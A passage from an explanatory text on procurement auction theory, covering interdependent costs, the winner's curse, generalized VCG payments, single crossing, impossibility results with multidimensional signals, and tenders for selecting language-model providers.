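With 50,000 jobs, strategic reports more than doubled the average loss under frozen prices, although the result varied a lot between runs. With 200,000 jobs or more, strategic reports made almost no difference, and frozen prices did far better than explore-then-commit. This is only one example, and the search did not look for an equilibrium, but it suggests that exact honesty matters more when the buyer has fewer jobs.

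### Buying answers from language models

These methods suit the market for large language models, where a user may send thousands of similar questions to providers that differ in both cost and accuracy. Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, designed a tender for this market that learns which provider is best for each kind of question. They aim to maximize the user's own gain, so they rank providers by virtual cost instead of actual cost.

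Patra and colleagues' mechanism adds small random changes to the providers' reports. The correct payment to a provider depends on how often it would have won with higher reports. The user cannot observe this directly, but the random changes make it possible to estimate. Patra and colleagues prove that the method makes any award rule truthful if reporting a lower cost never reduces a provider's chance of winning. They then present a learning rule meant to meet this condition with regret of order √*T*.

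Chen and colleagues found two gaps in the proof for this learning rule. One step assumes that quality estimates do not depend on reported costs, but the rule uses those costs to draw up a shortlist of promising providers and tests only the providers on it. Another step does not account for the fact that a provider can push others off the shortlist by lowering its reported cost. The mechanism may still be approximately truthful, but nobody has yet shown that it is exactly truthful.

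*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) also allows for providers that don't know their own costs. The cost of an answer depends on its length, which varies from task to task, so a provider has to learn its average cost by answering questions. The user sets a minimum standard of accuracy, and a platform runs a second-price tender for each question among the providers that might still meet that standard. Providers that have answered few questions get an advantage in the ranking, and the platform sometimes hires one at the maximum price just to test it.

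In this design, each provider's best bid is its current estimate of its average cost, provided that it judges strategies by their worst case, as Rontogiannis and colleagues assume. A provider that does not know how many questions are left cannot rule out that the current one is the last, when it would gain nothing by influencing what the platform learns. Providers that know the number of questions may gain by bidding differently, but the gain per question shrinks toward zero as that number grows.

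Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform on 70,000 simulated questions, using recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models. By the end, it sent at least 96% of questions to the cheapest provider that met the standard. But it could be slow to learn, and needed about 11,000 questions to exclude one model that fell short of the required accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

Whether users saved money depended on how close the qualified providers' costs were. On graduate-level science questions, the two providers that met the standard had similar costs. Excluding the tests, users paid 10% more than the winner's cost, or 12% less than its list price. On school mathematics problems, the winner's closest qualified rival was much more expensive, and users paid 37% more than the list price. Because the real costs are private, these comparisons rely on Rontogiannis and colleagues' assumption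 that every list price was 25% above cost.

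## What happens when one supplier's cost depends on what another supplier knows?

In the examples so far, no supplier's cost has depended on what another supplier knows. Now suppose several firms are bidding to lay a building's foundations, and each has drilled a test hole in a different part of the site. The firms' costs are interdependent, because soft ground anywhere on the site would make the work more expensive for whichever firm did it, so each firm would change its estimate if it saw its rivals' results.

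A supplier's signal is its private evidence about these costs. Here the signal is a single number, which is higher when the test finds softer ground (signals with several parts cause further problems). A supplier that knows only its own signal doesn't know its own cost, so it cannot bid that cost in a second-price tender.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a job would cost either of two firms the average of their two signals. Each signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other. A firm with a signal of 40 expects its rival's signal to be 50 on average, so it estimates the cost at 45. In a pay-as-bid tender, it adds a margin of 5 and bids 50.

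If its rival bids in the same way, the firm wins only when the rival's signal is above 40. The rival's signal then averages 70, so the job costs 55 on average and the firm loses 5. This loss is known as the winner's curse. It occurs because winning implies that the other firm found softer ground, which raises the expected cost of the job.

A firm can avoid the winner's curse by estimating the cost as if it had already won. With a signal of 40, it would start from 55 instead of 45. *Winner's bliss* (Echenique and Ho, 2026) points out that bidders in equilibrium make this correction, so the curse harms only those who fail to make it.

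Echenique and Ho study the opposite case, in which good news for one bidder is bad news for the others. In their example, an oil company and a gas company bid for the same offshore tract. If the oil company wins, the gas company probably found little sign of gas, which makes oil more likely. The tract is then worth more to the winner than its own survey suggested. The same could happen in a tender if one builder's method suited clay and the other's suited rock.

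### Why the second-price rule can pick the wrong winner

Even bidders that allow for the winner's curse cannot put their rivals' evidence into a sealed bid. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, show why this matters with a sale to three bidders. Their values depend on three signals:

- Bidder 1's value is *s*₁ + ½*s*₂ + ¼*s*₃.
- Bidder 2's value is *s*₂ + ¼*s*₁ + ½*s*₃.
- Bidder 3's value is *s*₃.

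If the first two signals are both 1, the best winner depends on the third.

| Third signal | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Value to bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.20 |

Bidder 1 should win in the first case and bidder 2 in the second. But neither knows the third signal, so each submits the same sealed bid in both cases. Whichever of them bids more will be the wrong winner in one case.

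An open auction can avoid this mistake. Bidder 3 drops out when the price reaches its signal, so the other two learn that signal and can take it into account. With private costs, open auctions and second-price tenders lead to the same result, but with interdependent costs and three or more suppliers they may not.

### A price that the winner's signal cannot change

A buyer that knows how costs depend on signals can ask each supplier for its signal and calculate the costs itself. Suppose supplier 1's cost is *s*₁ + ½*s*₂, supplier 2's is *s*₂ + ½*s*₁, and the buyer wants the job done whatever the signals are. If the signals are 40 and 60, the costs are 70 and 80, so the buyer should hire supplier 1.

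The ordinary VCG formula would pay supplier 1 its rival's cost of 80. The buyer calculates that cost as 60 plus half of the signal supplier 1 reports, so supplier 1 can raise its payment by overstating its signal. If it reports 58, the buyer calculates costs of 88 for supplier 1 and 89 for its rival. Supplier 1 still wins, and it receives 89 instead of 80.

The generalized VCG rule removes this incentive by basing the price on supplier 1's critical signal, the highest signal it could have reported and still won. When supplier 2 reports 60, the calculated costs are equal if supplier 1 also reports 60, so the critical signal is 60. The buyer pays supplier 1 what its cost would have been at that signal, which is 60 + 30 = 90. Supplier 1's report does not affect this price.

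Supplier 1 now does best by reporting honestly if supplier 2 is honest. Supplier 1's true cost is its signal plus 30, so at a price of 90 it profits only if its signal is below 60. An honest report wins the job in exactly those cases. If its signal were 70, it could still win by reporting 50, but it would receive 90 for work that cost it 100.

The buyer pays 90 although supplier 2 could do the job for 80. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*, explain that the rule for choosing the winner determines the payment here, as it does with private costs. In any truthful sale mechanism that makes no random choices, the winner pays what the item would be worth to it at its critical signal.

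### Honesty depends on the others being honest

Suppose supplier 2's signal is 60 but it reports 45. If supplier 1 honestly reports 40, it still wins, but its critical signal is now 45 and it receives only 45 + 22.5 = 67.5. The ground is as soft as before, so the work still costs 70 and supplier 1 loses 2.5. It would have done better to report a signal above 45 and lose the contract. Supplier 2 loses nothing by lying, because it would also have earned zero by telling the truth.

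Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. It is an ex post equilibrium, meaning it is best for each supplier whatever the signals are, provided the other suppliers are honest. An honest supplier is likewise guaranteed not to lose money only if the others are honest. Eden and colleagues explain that a designer cannot expect dominant strategies in this setting, because one participant's false report can distort the calculation of everyone else's values.

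Suppliers still need to know less in an ex post equilibrium than in a Bayesian one. Supplier 1 has to trust supplier 2 to report honestly, but it doesn't need to know how likely each signal is. It also wouldn't want to change its own report if it later learned supplier 2's signal.

### Bids that depend on the other supplier's cost

The generalized rule requires the buyer to know both cost formulas, which Dasgupta and Maskin consider a strong assumption. A buyer may not even know what tests the firms have carried out. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore let bidders submit contingent bids, in which each bidder states what it would bid for every value the other might have.

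In the tender, supplier 1 knows that its own signal is 40. If supplier 2's cost turns out to be *c*₂, then supplier 2's signal must be *c*₂ − 20. Supplier 1's cost is therefore 40 + ½(*c*₂ − 20), and it submits the formula

*c*₁ = 30 + ½*c*₂

Supplier 2 reasons in the same way from its signal of 60 and submits

*c*₂ = 45 + ½*c*₁

The buyer solves the two equations and finds costs of 70 and 80, so it hires supplier 1. To set the price, it finds the cost at which supplier 1 would have tied with supplier 2. Setting both costs in supplier 2's formula equal to *c* gives *c* = 45 + ½*c*, so the price is 90. The buyer reaches the same result as before without knowing anything about the ground or the tests.

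Each supplier must now also know how its rival's cost relates to its own, although with two suppliers they only need to get right the point where the two costs are equal. That point is 60 in supplier 1's formula and 90 in supplier 2's. If they bid these amounts in an ordinary second-price tender, supplier 1 again wins and receives 90. The ordinary rule is therefore efficient with two suppliers, even though neither bids its true cost.

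A bidder that knows nothing about its rival can submit a single number and will do about as well as in an ordinary second-price auction. With three or more bidders, the formulas may have several solutions, so Dasgupta and Maskin add a second round in which the bidders choose among them. In their three-bidder example, bidder 3's bid decides which of the other two wins, but bidder 3 cannot win itself, so it gains nothing by making that bid accurate. Dasgupta and Maskin say that extra rules could give it a reason to be honest, but these rules would make the auction more complicated.

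### The single-crossing condition

Supplier 1 has a single critical signal because its signal affects its own cost more than its rival's. Each extra point adds 1 to its own cost and only ½ to supplier 2's, so once supplier 1 has become the more expensive firm, a higher signal cannot make it the cheaper one again. The general requirement is the single-crossing condition. Wherever suppliers *i* and *j* tie for the lowest cost, it requires

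∂*c*ᵢ/∂*s*ᵢ > ∂*c*ⱼ/∂*s*ᵢ

The left side is the rate at which supplier *i*'s cost rises with its own signal, and the right side is the rate at which supplier *j*'s cost rises with *i*'s signal. With private costs, the right side is zero, so the condition holds whenever *i*'s cost rises with its own signal.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that efficiency may be impossible without this condition. In their example, two drillers want the right to drill on the same land for oil, which sells for 4 a unit. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and spends 2 on each unit. Driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and spends 1 on each unit. Only driller 1 has tested the land and knows that it holds *s* units. The rights are worth 2*s* − 1 to driller 1 and 3*s* − 2 to driller 2, so driller 1 should get them if *s* is between ½ and 1, and driller 2 if *s* is above 1.

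Consider two possible quantities, 0.8 and 1.5. At 0.8 the rights are worth 0.6 to driller 1 and 0.4 to driller 2. At 1.5 they are worth 2 and 2.5. Write *R*(*s*) for the money that driller 1 receives if it reports *s*, which is negative if it has to pay. An efficient mechanism must satisfy two conditions:

- If the true quantity is 1.5, driller 1 must not gain by reporting 0.8 and getting the rights, so *R*(1.5) ≥ 2 + *R*(0.8).
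- If the true quantity is 0.8, it must not gain by reporting 1.5 and giving them up, so 0.6 + *R*(0.8) ≥ *R*(1.5).

*R*(1.5) would have to exceed *R*(0.8) by at least 2 and by at most 0.6, which is impossible. Any other pair of quantities on either side of 1 leads to the same contradiction. Driller 1 wants the rights more when there is more oil, but efficiency requires it to lose them when the quantity exceeds 1.

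The argument assumes that nobody except the winning driller can measure the oil, even afterwards, and that the drillers' signals are independent. If the signals were correlated, bets like the ones in Myerson's example could make an efficient auction possible.

Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, identify exactly which rules for choosing a winner can be truthful when each bidder's value is a convex function of its own signal, meaning that it rises at a constant or increasing rate. A bidder's chance of winning must not fall as its signal rises, except within a range of low signals that don't affect the bidder's own value. Within that range, its chance of winning can vary freely as long as it is never higher than at signals above the range. In the oil example, driller 1's chance of winning would have to drop from 1 to 0 as *s* passed 1, although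 its value was still rising.

Single crossing may not be enough to make an open auction efficient. Echenique and Ho prove that, when good news for one bidder is bad for the rest, the auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium if an equal rise in everyone's signals would raise everyone's value. They also show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the values are 2 + *s*₁ − 2*s*₂ and 2 + *s*₂ − 2*s*₁, which satisfy single crossing, and each bidder stays in until the price reaches what the item would be worth if both signals were equal. With signals of 0.5 and 0.7, bidder 2 drops out at 1.3, and bidder 1 pays 1.3 for an item worth 1.1 to it.

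### Will suppliers reach the efficient equilibrium?

Single crossing makes honest reporting an ex post equilibrium, but Chung and Ely (2019) show in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that there are generally a great many equilibria, most of them inefficient.

In the second-price tender with two suppliers, each supplier bids 1.5 times its signal in the efficient equilibrium. Following Chung and Ely's method, suppose that the suppliers instead bid as follows when their signals are between 50 and 60:

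- Supplier 1 bids 50 plus half its signal.
- Supplier 2 bids 60 plus half its signal.

If the signals are 58 and 52, the costs are 84 and 81, so supplier 2 should win. But supplier 1 bids 79 and supplier 2 bids 86, so supplier 1 wins and makes a profit of 2. Supplier 2 could win only by bidding below 79, and it would then receive 79 for work that cost it 81. Neither supplier can gain by changing its bid, for this or any other pair of signals.

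With private costs, every inefficient equilibrium of this tender relies on dominated bids, which are never better than an honest bid and sometimes worse. But if costs are interdependent and the range of altered bids is narrow enough, none of the altered bids in such an equilibrium is dominated at first, and suppliers can rule them out only by reasoning in several steps.

Suppose signals run from 0 to 100. Only a supplier with a signal from 40 to 90 could then sensibly bid 90. A supplier with a signal below 40 would have a cost below 90 whatever its rival's signal was, so it would be glad to win at slightly less than 90 and should bid lower. A supplier with a signal above 90 would lose money at 90 whatever its rival's signal was, so it should bid higher.

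Each supplier can now assume that a rival who bids 90 has a signal in this range. For a supplier that wins at 90, the job must then cost between 20 and 45 more than its own signal, so suppliers with signals below 45 or above 70 will not bid 90. The next two steps narrow the range to 55–67.5 and then to 56.25–62.5. It keeps shrinking toward 60, the signal at which a supplier bids 90 in the efficient equilibrium.

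Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single crossing is enough for this process to leave only efficient outcomes. This supports the generalized rule, but it assumes that suppliers carry out several rounds of this reasoning. They may not, since many bidders in laboratory auctions fail to find even a dominant strategy.

With three or more bidders, the process needs a stronger condition. In the symmetric case that Chung and Ely solve, a bidder's own signal must affect its value more than all its rivals' signals combined. If each supplier's cost were its own signal plus half of each rival's, this condition would fail with three suppliers, although single crossing would still hold. Some other mechanism might still work, because the revelation principle does not apply to this kind of step-by-step elimination.

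### What a buyer can guarantee without single crossing

When full efficiency is impossible, a truthful mechanism may still choose a reasonably good winner. In the oil example, the organizer could give the rights to driller 1 whenever the land is worth drilling. With 10 units of oil, driller 1 would make 19, while driller 2 would have made 28. However much oil there is, driller 1 makes at least two-thirds of what driller 2 could have made.

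Eden and colleagues generalize this idea with a number *c*, which limits how badly a setting can violate single crossing. A change in one bidder's signal may change a rival's value by at most *c* times as much as it changes the bidder's own value. In the oil example, *c* is 1.5. With two bidders, a truthful mechanism can guarantee at least 1/*c* of the highest value, and no mechanism without random choices can guarantee more in every such setting.

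If there is no limit on *c*, no truthful mechanism can guarantee a better result than choosing one of the *n* bidders at random. A slightly altered version of Eden and colleagues' example shows why. Each bidder values an item at 1 if all its rivals have high signals, slightly more if its own signal is high too, and zero otherwise. High signals are rare, so when the item is worth anything, almost always exactly one bidder has a low signal, and only that bidder wants the item. An efficient mechanism would give it the item for certain. But under a truthful mechanism, a bidder's chance of winning cannot fall when its own signal changes from low to high, so every bidder would also have to win for certain when all the signals were high. Since there is only one item, the bidders' chances of winning in that case average at most 1/*n*, and so do their chances of winning when each is the only one with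 a low signal.

Later work replaces single crossing with the assumption of diminishing effects, meaning that each signal matters less when the other signals are higher. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) puts the best possible guarantee under this assumption between 30% and 50% of the highest value.

These results assume that the organizer knows the formula that relates each bidder's value to the signals. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Goldner and Zheng, 2021) shows that without this knowledge, no mechanism can guarantee more than a random choice would, even with single crossing. A bidder can then report a low signal to make the item look less valuable to its rivals, and lie about its own formula to make the item look more valuable to itself. Contingent bids do not solve the problem, because they require bidders to know something about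 one another's formulas. But if effects are diminishing, a mechanism in *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) guarantees 20% of the highest value, even when the formulas are private.

Such guarantees are harder to obtain in tenders than in sales. In an example adapted from Loiseau and colleagues, two contractors, Alice and Bob, compete to renovate a house, and only Bob knows whether it is sound. Alice would repair the house, which would cost her 1 if it is sound and 100 if it is not. Bob would rebuild it, which would cost him 10 if it is sound and 11 if it is not.

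| Condition of the house | Alice's cost | Bob's cost | Efficient choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 10 | Alice |
| Not sound | 100 | 11 | Bob |

The efficient rule would hire Bob only when his cost was higher, so no payments can make the rule truthful. If the buyer applied the second-price rule to calculated costs, Bob could report a sound house as unsound and receive 100 for work that cost him 10.

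In a sale with two bidders, choosing the winner by coin toss achieves at least half of the highest value on average. In this tender, a coin toss would make the average cost of renovating a sound house 5.5 instead of 1. The ratio of these two costs grows without limit as Alice's cost approaches zero.

A buyer could try to calculate the best truthful rule for its own case. Loiseau and colleagues show that if the rule can make random choices, this calculation is fairly quick relative to the size of a table listing every supplier's cost for every combination of signals. Without random choices, the problem is NP-hard even with four suppliers. The table also grows very quickly. Ten suppliers with ten possible signals each have ten billion combinations, and choosing the winner of a single tender can require looking up roughly that many costs.

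## What becomes impossible when information is both multidimensional and interdependent?

VCG can award the contract efficiently even when each supplier has many private cost figures. The generalized rule can do so when one supplier's evidence affects another's cost, provided that single crossing holds and each supplier's evidence is a single number. When each supplier's evidence consists of several numbers and also affects other suppliers' costs, there is usually no efficient mechanism, however much the buyer is willing to spend.

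Suppose two suppliers compete to lay foundations. Each knows *x*, the part of the cost that is specific to that supplier, such as its labor and equipment, and *y*, the extra cost that its test hole implies for whoever does the job. Supplier 1's cost is *x*₁ + *y*₁ + *y*₂, and supplier 2's is *x*₂ + *y*₁ + *y*₂. The four numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer values the job at 300, so it is always worth doing.

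The ground adds the same amount to both suppliers' costs, so the buyer should hire the supplier with the lower *x*. If supplier 2's *x* is 35, supplier 1 should win if its type (*x*, *y*) is (20, 50) and lose if it is (50, 20). But supplier 1's cost is 70 plus *y*₂ in either case, and it learns nothing about *y*₂ from its own test, so both types expect the same profit at any given price. Any rule therefore gives both types the same incentive to bid low.

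Eric Maskin published an example of this kind in 1992. In Dasgupta and Maskin's version, one oil driller has tested the eastern half of a tract and another has tested the western half. Each also privately knows its own drilling cost. A higher drilling cost can offset the value of more oil for the driller that knows about both, but only the oil matters to its rival.

### Why no payments can separate the two types

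The argument leaves a small gap. If supplier 1 is indifferent between two messages, it could send one when its type is (20, 50) and the other when it is (50, 20). Dasgupta and Maskin exclude this by considering only equilibria in which a participant always behaves the same way when it faces the same decision. A slightly longer proof shows that such ties could hardly help anyway.

By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider truthful mechanisms. Suppose supplier 1 reports *r* and supplier 2 is honest. Write *q*(*r*) for supplier 1's chance of winning, and *m*(*r*) for its expected payment minus the expected cost that *y*₂ adds when it wins. Because the signals are independent, neither depends on supplier 1's true type. If its *x* and *y* add up to *z*, its expected profit is

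*m*(*r*) − *z* × *q*(*r*)

This has the same form as the profit of a supplier with a private cost of *z*, so suppliers will report honestly only if a type with a lower total wins at least as often as any type with a higher total.

Efficiency conflicts with this rule. Among the types with a total of 70, *x* ranges from 0 to 70, so an efficient mechanism would let some of them win 100% of the time and others only 30%. Every type with a total below 70 would then have to win 100% of the time, and every type with a total above 70 at most 30%. The gap at 70 takes up the range from 30% to 100%, so no other total can have a gap there. Since all the gaps must fit between 0% and 100% without overlapping, at most one total can have a gap of more than 50 percentage points, but efficiency requires a gap that large at every total between 50 and 150.

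The same reasoning limits smaller gaps. For example, at most ten totals can have a gap of 10 points or more, and at most a hundred can have a gap of 1 point or more. A supplier's total has zero probability of being one of these exceptions, so in practice the supplier's chance of winning can depend only on *x* + *y*.

Packing the two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that (20, 50) became 2500, would not help. The one-number theory usually assumes that costs rise steadily with the signal, and Bikhchandani (2006) points out in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that this would no longer be true. For example, the type (9, 90) would become 0990, which is lower than 2500, but its cost is higher.

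The problem remains even when each supplier's cost depends only slightly on the other's information. Suppose supplier 1's cost is *x*₁ + *y*₁ + 0.1*y*₂, and supplier 2's has the same form. Supplier 1 still cares about *x* + *y*, but the efficient choice is now the supplier with the lower *x* + 0.9*y*. The types (20, 50) and (50, 20) both have *x* + *y* = 70, but their values of *x* + 0.9*y* are 65 and 68. If the rival's value is 66, the first type should win and the second should lose. The loss is small, however, because a buyer that hires the supplier with the lower *x* + *y* will never choose one whose cost exceeds its rival's by more than 10.

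### The congruence condition

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1998) shows how general the problem is. It assumes that signals are independent, payoffs are quasilinear, and each signal has a constant effect on each participant's payoff. One of its theorems covers information that matters to others but not to the person who has it. Maskin's example fits this theorem if we describe supplier 1 by its total *z* and its *y*. For a given *z*, *y* does not affect supplier 1's own profit, but it determines who should win.

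The main theorem applies even if every signal affects its owner's cost. Suppose two suppliers will build a road together, and the buyer must choose between routes A and B. Supplier 1 has a signal *a* about route A and a signal *b* about route B. If the buyer chooses A, each point of *a* adds 1 to each supplier's cost. If the buyer chooses B, each point of *b* adds 1 to supplier 1's cost but nothing to supplier 2's.

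Supplier 1's preference between the routes depends on *a* − *b*, while the comparison of total costs depends on 2*a* − *b*. Route A is cheaper for supplier 1 by 10 whether its signals are (30, 40) or (40, 50). Its costs are 10 higher in the second case whichever route the buyer chooses, so the increase does not affect its incentives. But 2*a* − *b* is 20 in the first case and 30 in the second. If supplier 2's information makes A the better route only when 2*a* − *b* is below 25, the buyer should choose A in the first case and B in the second, but supplier 1 has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

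In general, let each point of *a* add α to supplier 1's own cost on route A and α\* to the two suppliers' combined cost. Let β and β\* be the corresponding effects of *b* on route B. Let *q*A and *q*B be the probabilities that the buyer chooses routes A and B, given supplier 1's honest report, and let *U*(*a*, *b*) be supplier 1's expected payoff.

An honest report is already supplier 1's best choice, so a small change in *a* affects its expected payoff only by changing its cost when the buyer chooses A. The same holds for *b* and route B. This gives

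∂*U*/∂*a* = −α*q*A and ∂*U*/∂*b* = −β*q*B

Moving from one pair of signals to another must change *U* by the same amount whether *a* or *b* changes first. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained does not depend on the path. Mathematically, the cross-derivatives of *U* must be equal, so

α × ∂*q*A/∂*b* = β × ∂*q*B/∂*a*

Efficiency also determines how these probabilities change. A small rise in *b* switches the choice from B to A only if the two routes were almost tied. If *g* measures how likely such near-ties are, ∂*q*A/∂*b* = β\**g*. Similarly, ∂*q*B/∂*a* = α\**g*. Substituting these into the previous equation and canceling *g* leaves

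α/β = α\*/β\*

Jehiel and Moldovanu's congruence condition requires the importance of *a* relative to *b* to be the same for supplier 1 as for everyone combined. The road example fails this condition because the ratio is 1 for supplier 1 and 2 for the two suppliers together.

With private costs, the condition always holds because supplier 1's signals affect nobody else, so α\* = α and β\* = β. It also holds when each signal affects every participant equally. With two suppliers, α\* is then 2α and β\* is 2β. In other cases it holds only by exact coincidence. If α, β and the effect of *a* on supplier 2 are all 1, the effect of *b* on supplier 2 must also be exactly 1, and 0.99 would break the condition. The condition therefore fails generically, meaning for all but a negligible set of possible values.

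When each supplier's signal is a single number, Jehiel and Moldovanu require only an inequality. If a supplier's signal affects its own payoff more under one outcome than under another, it must also affect total surplus more under that outcome. This weaker condition is related to single crossing and can still hold after small changes in the numbers.

The impossibility result covers Bayesian equilibrium, so the buyer cannot avoid it by requiring only that honesty be each bidder's best choice on average when the others are honest. It also holds even without budget or participation constraints. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem leaves open the possibility that an outside subsidy could make trade efficient, but no subsidy can do so here.

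The kind of information the impossibility result requires is also common. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of firms competing for licenses to use an innovation. Each firm's fixed and marginal costs affect its rivals' profits in different ways, so combining them into one number loses relevant information. Jehiel and Moldovanu acknowledge that independence is the most restrictive assumption.

### Honesty whatever the signals are

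Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem rules out full efficiency but not a reasonably good mechanism. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves a harsher result for a buyer that wants honesty to be an ex post equilibrium. In generic settings with multidimensional, interdependent information, a rule without random choices can achieve this only if it chooses the same outcome regardless of the reports.

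The choice of route shows why. With supplier 2's signals fixed, supplier 1's payment can depend only on which route the buyer chooses. Otherwise, supplier 1 would misreport to get a better payment for the same route. Where a small change in its signals would switch the buyer's choice, supplier 1 must therefore be indifferent between routes A and B. The same applies to supplier 2, so both suppliers must be indifferent at every point on the border between the signals that lead to A and those that lead to B. This requires both suppliers to trade off one signal against another at the same rates, but for almost all cost formulas these rates differ.

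A buyer might accept a slightly weaker kind of honesty, in which each supplier's strategy is best given what the mechanism reveals to it. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, give an example in which this weaker requirement avoids the impossibility.

Bikhchandani found that the 2006 theorem does not apply to an ordinary sale or tender. The theorem assumes that for any two outcomes, at least two participants care which one occurs. This fails when losing suppliers do not care who wins, because only supplier 1 then cares whether the buyer hires it or buys nothing. A mechanism can use "buy nothing" as a buffer between hiring supplier 1 and hiring supplier 2, so it does not need a border that suits both.

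Bikhchandani proved that useful ex post mechanisms exist in this setting if a rise in a bidder's signals raises its own value at least as much as it raises its rival's. In one example, two bidders compete for an item, and each has a signal *p* that affects only its own value and a signal *c* that affects both bidders' values. Bidder 1's value is *p*₁ + *c*₁*c*₂ and bidder 2's is *p*₂ + *c*₁*c*₂, so the item should go to the bidder with the higher *p*.

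The seller can offer each bidder a price that depends only on the other's report, and sell to a bidder whose value exceeds that price. If the price is the rival's *p* + *c*, the item never goes to the bidder who values it less. A lower price, the rival's *p* + *c*², leads to more sales but sometimes to the wrong bidder. Suppose bidder 1's signals are (0.5, 0.2) and bidder 2's are (0.4, 0.8), which makes their values 0.66 and 0.56. Neither buys at the higher prices, 1.2 and 0.7. At the lower prices, 1.04 and 0.54, bidder 2 buys although bidder 1 values the item more.

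The table gives the average results when the four signals are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An unsold item counts as worth zero.

| Rule | Chance of a sale | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice, which no mechanism can achieve | 100% | 0.92 |
| Price equal to the rival's *p* + *c*² | 88% | 0.82 |
| Always give the item to bidder 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
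| Price equal to the rival's *p* + *c* | 61% | 0.60 |

A seller that wants never to sell to the wrong bidder would do worse here than one that ignored the bidders' information. Bikhchandani proved that no other ex post mechanism does at least as well as the one with the lower prices for every combination of signals and better for some.

### The best a truthful tender can do

Since full efficiency is impossible, Dasgupta and Maskin look for constrained efficiency, the best choice possible given the participants' incentives. Their method reduces each supplier's information to the one number that matters to the supplier itself. In the foundations example, this is its total, *t* = *x* + *y*.

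On average, half of a supplier's total comes from *y*. Given both totals, supplier 1's expected cost is therefore *t*₁ + ½*t*₂, and supplier 2's is *t*₂ + ½*t*₁. These expected costs satisfy single crossing, so the buyer can apply the generalized VCG rule to the totals. The buyer hires the supplier with the lower total and pays that supplier 1.5 times the other's total.

Suppose supplier 1's type is (20, 50) and supplier 2's is (35, 45). Supplier 1 wins because its total is 70 and supplier 2's is 80, and it receives 120 for work that costs it 115. Supplier 1 would also have won with type (50, 20), even though supplier 2 could then have done the job for 15 less.

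Because of such mistakes, the winner's *x* averages 38.3 under this rule, compared with 33.3 under the efficient choice. It would average 50 if the buyer picked a supplier at random, so the rule captures 70% of what the buyer could gain by choosing well. No other truthful mechanism produces a larger average surplus in this example, because a supplier's chance of winning can depend only on its total.

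An honest supplier can still lose money in a single tender. If supplier 2's type were (0, 80), supplier 1 would again receive 120, but the work would cost it 150. The buyer could avoid this by paying supplier 1 *x*₂ + 2*y*₂. Supplier 1's profit would then always equal the difference between the two totals, so honesty would be an ex post equilibrium. But supplier 2 would have no reason to divide its total correctly between *x* and *y*. It could report (80, 0) without losing anything, and supplier 1 would receive only 80.

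Each supplier's information is easy to reduce to one number only when the supplier cares about a single question, such as whether it wins. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that when three or more outcomes matter to a supplier, the right way to combine its signals depends on the mechanism, so the designer must work out both together, which is much harder. This affects tenders for several different jobs and tenders in which a losing firm cares which rival wins.

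### Betting on a rival's evidence

Neighboring test holes often give similar results, so the suppliers' signals may be correlated. Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s how a designer can use this correlation, with bets like those in Myerson's earlier example. Such bets can make the efficient choice possible in the foundations example.

Suppose each *y* is either 20 or 50, while *x* is still independent of everything else. The buyer hires the supplier with the lower reported *x* and pays it the other supplier's *x* plus both reported values of *y*. If the reports are honest, the winner receives what the job would have cost its rival. But a supplier whose *y* is 20 could claim 50 and raise its payment by 30.

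The buyer therefore requires any supplier that reports 50 to accept a bet on the other's report. The supplier wins the bet if the other also reports 50 and loses it if the other reports 20. The bet must be fair for a supplier whose *y* is 50, but it must cost a supplier whose *y* is 20 an average of 30, because that is the most the supplier could gain by lying. The stakes needed depend on how strongly the signals are correlated.

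| Chance the other's *y* is 50, if own *y* is 50 | Chance the other's *y* is 50, if own *y* is 20 | Amount won | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| 51% | 49% | 735 | 765 |

The gap between winning and losing equals 30 divided by the difference in the two probabilities, so it grows without limit as the correlation disappears. In the second row, an honest supplier could lose more than twice what the job is worth to the buyer. Few firms would accept this, and some could not pay. The buyer would also have to know the probabilities very accurately, because a small error would make a bet this large unfair to honest suppliers.

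Zik's *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* reports a more general result that Johnson and coauthors published in 2003. Approximate efficiency is possible when each value of a participant's signal implies a different distribution of the others' signals, and everyone knows these distributions. Correlation between signals is therefore an exception to Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem, but a buyer can rely on it safely only when it is strong and well understood.

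### Waiting for the actual costs

Another way out is to delay some of the payments. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem assumes that payments depend only on what participants report before the choice. Mezzetti (2003) showed that an efficient mechanism always exists if participants report again after the choice, once they know what they gained or lost from it.

In the first stage, the suppliers report their types and the buyer makes the efficient choice. In the second, each supplier reports its actual payoff, excluding payments, and receives the sum of everyone else's payoffs. The buyer can then deduct a fixed fee from each supplier, like the *h* in a Groves payment.

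Suppose supplier 1's type is (20, 50) and supplier 2's is (35, 25). The job would cost 95 if supplier 1 did it and 110 if supplier 2 did, so the buyer hires supplier 1. After the work, supplier 1 reports a cost of 95. Before fees, supplier 1 receives the buyer's value of 300 and keeps 205 after its costs. Supplier 2 receives 300 minus supplier 1's cost of 95, which is also 205.

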